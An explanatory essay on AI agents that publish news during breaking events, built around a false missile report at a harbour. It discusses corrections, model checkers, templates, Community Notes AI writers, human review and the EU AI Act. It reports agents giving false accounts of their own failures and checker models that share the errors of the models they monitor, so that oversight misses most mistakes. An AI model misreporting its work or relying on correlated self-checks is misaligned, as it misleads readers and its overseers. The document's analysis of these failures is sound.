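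*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) studied this kind of loop with agents that answered questions from stored notes, added their answers to the store and never deleted anything. The stores tended to end up either mostly true or mostly false. With leading models, false notes took over in 85% of runs. When every retrieved note was false, the models copied the error 71% of the time for the facts they knew least about and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A model knows nothing from training about an explosion after its cutoff, so the 71% figure is probably the better guide.

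Checking early did more good than checking more often. A filter that accepted only consistent notes made matters worse, because it favoured the false notes, which were in the majority. Labels showing where notes came from helped only when they were related to whether the notes were true. The exact rates depend heavily on how the agent retrieves its notes, and changing the method shifted the takeover rate by 50 percentage points. Even so, a label such as "written by this agent" may not be enough. The software should keep the agent's posts, and any report that traces back to them, out of the evidence for new claims.

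Cautious wording doesn't stop an agent's earlier posts from spreading a false claim either. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, had four models write articles over several rounds from a mixture of true and false reports. In runs where the models also received their own earlier articles, 92 of 96 last-round articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other runs. But only 14 endorsed it, down from 22.

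Liu also edited the false detail out of some of the earlier articles, but the models mostly repeated it because other reports still contained it. An agent therefore can't remove an error from what other agents will read just by correcting its own post. It also has to make the correction easy for them to find.

Agents can make similar mistakes with private notes. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes agents that wrote false explanations of their failures and kept acting on them despite contrary evidence. In some environments they could have solved the task without this memory. So after correcting a post, the software should also correct any notes and summaries that record the missile as fact.

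### Correcting the missile post

At 15:00 the government blames a fuel accident. The agent should then recheck its evidence, and it finds that all three news reports relied on one anonymous post. By 15:05 it can mark its original post as unsupported, without waiting for proof that there was no missile, and publish a notice: "At 14:45 this account reported that a missile had hit the harbour. We do not have reliable evidence for that. The government says it was a fuel accident."

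At 18:00 investigators confirm the fuel accident. The explosion was real and only the cause was wrong, so a short post needs a correction. A long article about a missile attack, with reactions from politicians and military analysts, would need withdrawing. The agent could publish this correction:

> CORRECTION: Investigators say a fuel accident, not a missile, caused today's explosion at the harbour. This account wrongly reported a missile at 14:45, relying on three news sites that had all repeated one anonymous post.

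The true cause comes first, in case people read or share only the opening. The correction identifies the error and explains how it happened without blaming the news sites for the agent's decision to trust them. The original post should stay online with its text struck through, a notice above it and a link to the correction. The agent has two simpler options, but both leave some people misinformed:

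| Response | A follower who read the 14:45 post | Someone with a screenshot of it | An agent that searches the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and marked original | Learns that it was wrong, if the correction reaches them | Can find the original and the correction | Finds the claim marked as false |
| Silent deletion | Learns nothing | Finds no explanation | Finds only the copies |
| New post that ignores the old one | Learns the cause, but not that the account made a mistake | Finds two conflicting posts | May use either post |

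Silent deletion does stop more people from seeing the original. This is a good reason to delete a post that names an innocent person, since every view of the marked version could add to the harm. The agent should then replace the post with a notice that withdraws the accusation without repeating the name. The missile post accuses no named person, and other sites have already copied it, so the agent gains little by removing it.

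A new post with only the investigators' finding is better than just deleting the missile claim, because it gives readers the right cause. But a follower who remembers the claim may think that investigators are still considering both explanations. The agent's records will also leave both explanations open unless its software marks the missile claim as superseded. The software should do that as soon as the correction goes out, then correct the 14:55 post about insurers and "the missile attack".

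## What can replace the editor who checks a report before release?

Many people who see an error don't see the correction, so it is better to catch mistakes before release. Reuters' 2008 rules required a second person to check even an 80-character alert. An agent that posts alone has no colleague to check its drafts, but its developer can give parts of the editor's job to another model, fixed templates, a crowd of volunteers or a person who reviews only the riskiest drafts.

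### A second model

A second language model can check each draft and block any that fail, as the checking programs at Redazione Zero do. It can detect a death toll that appears in none of the sources, or a statement credited to the wrong ministry. It might have stopped the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, because the web page behind the tip contained no description of a suspect.

But models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others also overrated the weaker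 ones, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose that a writer and a checker each make errors 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 8% of the writer's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, the chance that both are wrong is

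0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

so the checker would miss about 60% of the writer's errors.

A weaker checker is more independent but less useful. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was just 0.07, but the small ones were right about two thirds of the time. A similar calculation suggests that a small model would miss about 45% of the writer's errors and object to a third of the writer's correct answers. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from choosing between two responses, which is different from checking news.

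Developers can look for models that fail differently, but they can't identify them by company name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together. Two texts that share patterns take up less space together than two that don't. The least similar pairs of models had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. The study didn't test whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more accurate. A more direct test would be to give candidate checkers the agent's past mistakes and see which catches the most.

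A more encouraging result comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), in which agreement among different models picked out correct answers better than a single-model checker did on all seven reasoning tests. However, models can work out the answer to a mathematics problem from the question alone, while they would need outside evidence to establish what exploded at a harbour.

### Why the checker needs its own evidence

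A checker that reads the same search results as the writer will accept any false statement in them. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, altered one figure in the extracts from company filings that a model used to answer questions. They then compared a check against the altered extract with a check against the original:

| Model that wrote the answers | Errors caught using the altered extract | Errors caught using the original |
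|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, a reasoning model | 68% | 90% |

The figures in the last column are upper limits, because the researchers supplied the correct extract and a real checker would have to find it. Repeating the question did not reveal the errors. Mistral's five answers to each question agreed slightly more often after the alteration, although its accuracy had fallen from 50% to zero.

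The researchers' own financial assistant made a similar mistake in November 2026. When they asked about NVIDIA's revenue, it answered with figures from a sample file about a rival, AMD. Its automatic check approved the answer because every number matched the notes the model had used.

Adding roles helps little if they all read the same evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 claims with fixed evidence. In the most elaborate arrangement, two roles proposed quotations and an auditor judged each one. Using a larger auditor, or one from another model family, did not make the verdicts more accurate or more independent. Asking one small model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, raised its correct verdicts from 186 to 196.

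A checker should therefore start from the claim and run its own search, without seeing the writer's sources. This wouldn't be enough at 14:40, because the search would find the same three missile reports. The checker also has to ask who could know the cause of the explosion and whether they have said anything. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that no judge can recover a passage that the search never retrieved. If the passage doesn't exist yet, the checker can only block the draft.

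### Templates and trusted data

A template bot fills the gaps in fixed sentences with data from one trusted source. It can't invent a witness or overstate an official's remark, because it doesn't write its own sentences. The Los Angeles Times used a bot called Quakebot to turn earthquake alerts from the US Geological Survey into short news stories.

On 21 June 2017 the agency sent out an alert for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had struck off Santa Barbara, California, in 1925. Researchers had been recalculating the earthquake's location, and the agency's software treated their update as a new event. Quakebot published a story, which the newspaper retracted 20 minutes later, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*. The agency warns in its emails that no seismologist has reviewed them.

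The alert dated the earthquake 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, and *California earthquake alarm sounded* reports that this is why few other news organisations reacted to it. One line of code comparing the event's date with the current date would have stopped Quakebot. Checking a second source would have helped too, since millions of people would have felt such an earthquake. The newspaper at least corrected the mistake clearly. In a notice quoted in TheWrap's *Fake California earthquake alert sends Twitter into a tizzy* (2017), it identified the tweet it had deleted and explained that the earthquake "happened in 1925".

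A date check wouldn't catch every false alert. In December 2025 the agency's early-warning system sent phones in Nevada and California an alert about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened. That alert had a plausible date and came from the official source, so a bot would have needed a second source to catch the error.

Unlike Quakebot, which accurately repeated false data, Apple's news summaries introduced errors into accurate headlines. In December 2024, Apple's software condensed several BBC alerts into a notification, under the BBC's name, that falsely said the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025. A reliable source is therefore not enough if a model can freely reword it.

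Software can estimate how credible social media posts are, even though they don't come from a trusted source. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that found likely news among more than 12 million tweets a day and estimated how newsworthy and truthful each story was. It sent the results to Reuters journalists, who could investigate a promising but doubtful story. An agent that can only search the web can do little except wait when a story gets a middling credibility score.

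A template for the harbour could read "The port authority reports [event] at [place] at [time]". The agent could publish this by 14:05 if a second source, such as the fire service, agreed with the authority's notice. The template has no space for a cause, so the agent couldn't include the missile rumour. But somebody has to write the templates beforehand, and an unusual event may not fit any of them.

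### Approval by a crowd

X uses volunteers to check AI-written text before most users see it. Since September 2025, approved AI programs have been able to propose Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the principle that both people and AI can write notes, but only people rate them.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp approve whatever it liked. X's algorithm instead looks for agreement between raters who usually disagree. In simplified form, it explains each rating as

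average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and estimates all of these from past ratings. Suppose that ratings run from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, that the two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1, and that all raters are equally generous. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a slant of 0.5 explains the difference and the note's helpfulness is zero. If both camps rate it 0.9, its slant is zero and its helpfulness is 0.4. X displays a note only if its helpfulness passes a set threshold.

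AI writers also have to qualify before they can take part, under rules described in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A new writer's latest 50 notes must pass automatic checks for working links, abuse and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

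R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by an American think tank, covers the period from September 2025 to March 2026:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed to all users | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) found that raters approved 13% of their AI program's 1,614 notes for display, compared with 18% of human notes on the same posts. But X showed posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the program's notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. People who had rated every note on a post gave the AI notes higher scores. The evidence suggests that AI can write notes at least as well as the average volunteer.

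AI writers have also increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report that the number displayed each day grew by 86% in about a year. This has concentrated the work among a few contributors. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

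The raters do catch the kind of error that worries a news agent's developer. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that they kept an AI program's note from appearing after it dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". The program apparently lacked information about his second term. But raters have to see a draft to judge it, and one of them can take a screenshot, which is how the false note about MSNBC's protest video spread. The AI writers seem weakest at deciding whether a post needs a note. According to the R Street Institute, the most common reason raters gave for marking an AI note unhelpful was that nobody needed it.

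Crowd approval is too slow for the first hour of an event. A missile report submitted at 14:40 would get its verdict at about 20:40 if it took the median time, more than two and a half hours after investigators had confirmed the fuel accident. Even if the crowd were faster, at 14:40 the raters would have read the same three reports as the agent. The algorithm could also block a true report indefinitely. If a missile really had hit the harbour and one camp refused to believe it, only the other camp would support the report.

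### Asking a person about the riskiest drafts

An agent could post routine items, such as road closures and official statements, immediately and without approval. A person would have to approve the dangerous ones, meaning any draft that reports a death, accuses someone or says who carried out an attack.

Software should make this choice based on what the draft contains, not on how confident the model is, because three copies of the missile rumour may make the model very confident. The software also has to check every part of a draft. The invented 14:55 post about insurers looked like routine business news but mentioned "the missile attack" in passing, so a filter that checked only the main claim would have released it.

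The person reviewing a post has to do more than reread it. She should see where the evidence came from, for example "three reports, all from one anonymous post", and check something the agent can't, perhaps by calling the port authority. The system should also make her record what she checked. Several Associated Press editors saw the tip before the AP blamed Russian missiles for the explosion in Poland, but they thought someone else had vetted it.

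Finding a reviewer who is awake when needed is harder than finding one with enough time. Suppose the agent drafts 30 posts a day and refers three to a person, who takes five minutes to check each one. That is 15 minutes of work a day, but the drafts could arrive at any hour. When it is 14:40 at the harbour, it may be 03:40 where the operator lives. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even without allowing for holidays or illness. A large news agency can afford this, unlike someone who runs an account as a hobby.

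If nobody answers the agent's request for approval, the draft should stay unpublished. A timer that releases it after ten minutes would remove the check when the agent needs it most. Official safety warnings are an exception, because silence could do more harm than a false alarm. Without waiting for approval, the agent could repeat the fire service's advice to stay indoors, provided it names the fire service and leaves out what caused the emergency.

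### Laws, platform rules and agency policies

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act shortly before then but not this one, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

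The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define public interest broadly and require substantive review for the exception to apply, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. The exception lapses if AI makes a material change after the reviewer has signed off, so a post about the harbour needs a label if the agent adds a death toll after an editor approves it. Redazione Zero's publisher takes responsibility for its stories but approves none in advance, so the site probably can't rely on the exception.

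Labeling a post as AI-written doesn't make it more accurate. Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act allows an agent to publish a disputed claim that nobody has read, as long as the post carries that label.

X's rules are stricter for AI-written notes than for ordinary automated posts. An AI note writer needs a verified email address, a verified phone number and a record of acceptable drafts. Raters must also approve its notes, which X marks as AI-generated. An ordinary automated account can carry a label that names its operator, but it doesn't need anyone's approval before it posts about a disputed event.

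News agencies treat automated reports differently from text written by generative AI. The Associated Press has automated company earnings reports since 2014, and Reuters sends out some alerts automatically. But in August 2023, the Associated Press told its staff to treat anything a generative AI tool produced as unvetted source material. By that standard, an agent's draft about the harbour is closer to a tip than to a finished report.

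### Should an agent ever post alone about such events?

The main argument for a ban is that automated checks can't find information that isn't online. In the first hour after a reported missile strike on a harbour, that may include the evidence that would settle whether it happened. A second model can only reread or search what is already there, and volunteers mostly do the same, whereas a reporter can phone the harbour master. Readers lose little if one more account stays silent for an hour, but a false accusation can ruin someone's life or make a military crisis worse. Because models share errors, hundreds of agents might also publish the same false report within minutes, and each could then treat the others' posts as confirmation.

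Supporters of a ban can add that limits fail in unforeseen ways, as Anthropic's did when its model sent the false murder tip.

One reason to allow some unsupervised posts is that human review also fails. Experienced editors released the false reports about Poland, Boston and Tucson. In many places, especially at night or in smaller languages, there may be no editor available, and readers will turn to rumours instead. Banning unsupervised posts would also stop useful ones that require no judgement about a disputed fact, such as "The port authority reports an explosion. The fire service advises people nearby to stay indoors." If an agent may post only attributed official information and may not mention deaths, causes or blame, most of its remaining errors should resemble Quakebot's. Such errors can alarm people, but they accuse nobody and the publisher can correct them quickly.

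The two sides disagree mainly about whether such limits would hold, and a developer can test that before the agent goes live. The agent would draft posts about many past events, using pages saved during each event's first hour and publishing nothing, while the developer counted how many forbidden claims got past the software. A small test with no failures is weak evidence, because after n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. To show that the limits fail in fewer than 1% of events, the developer would need about 300 separate events without a failure.
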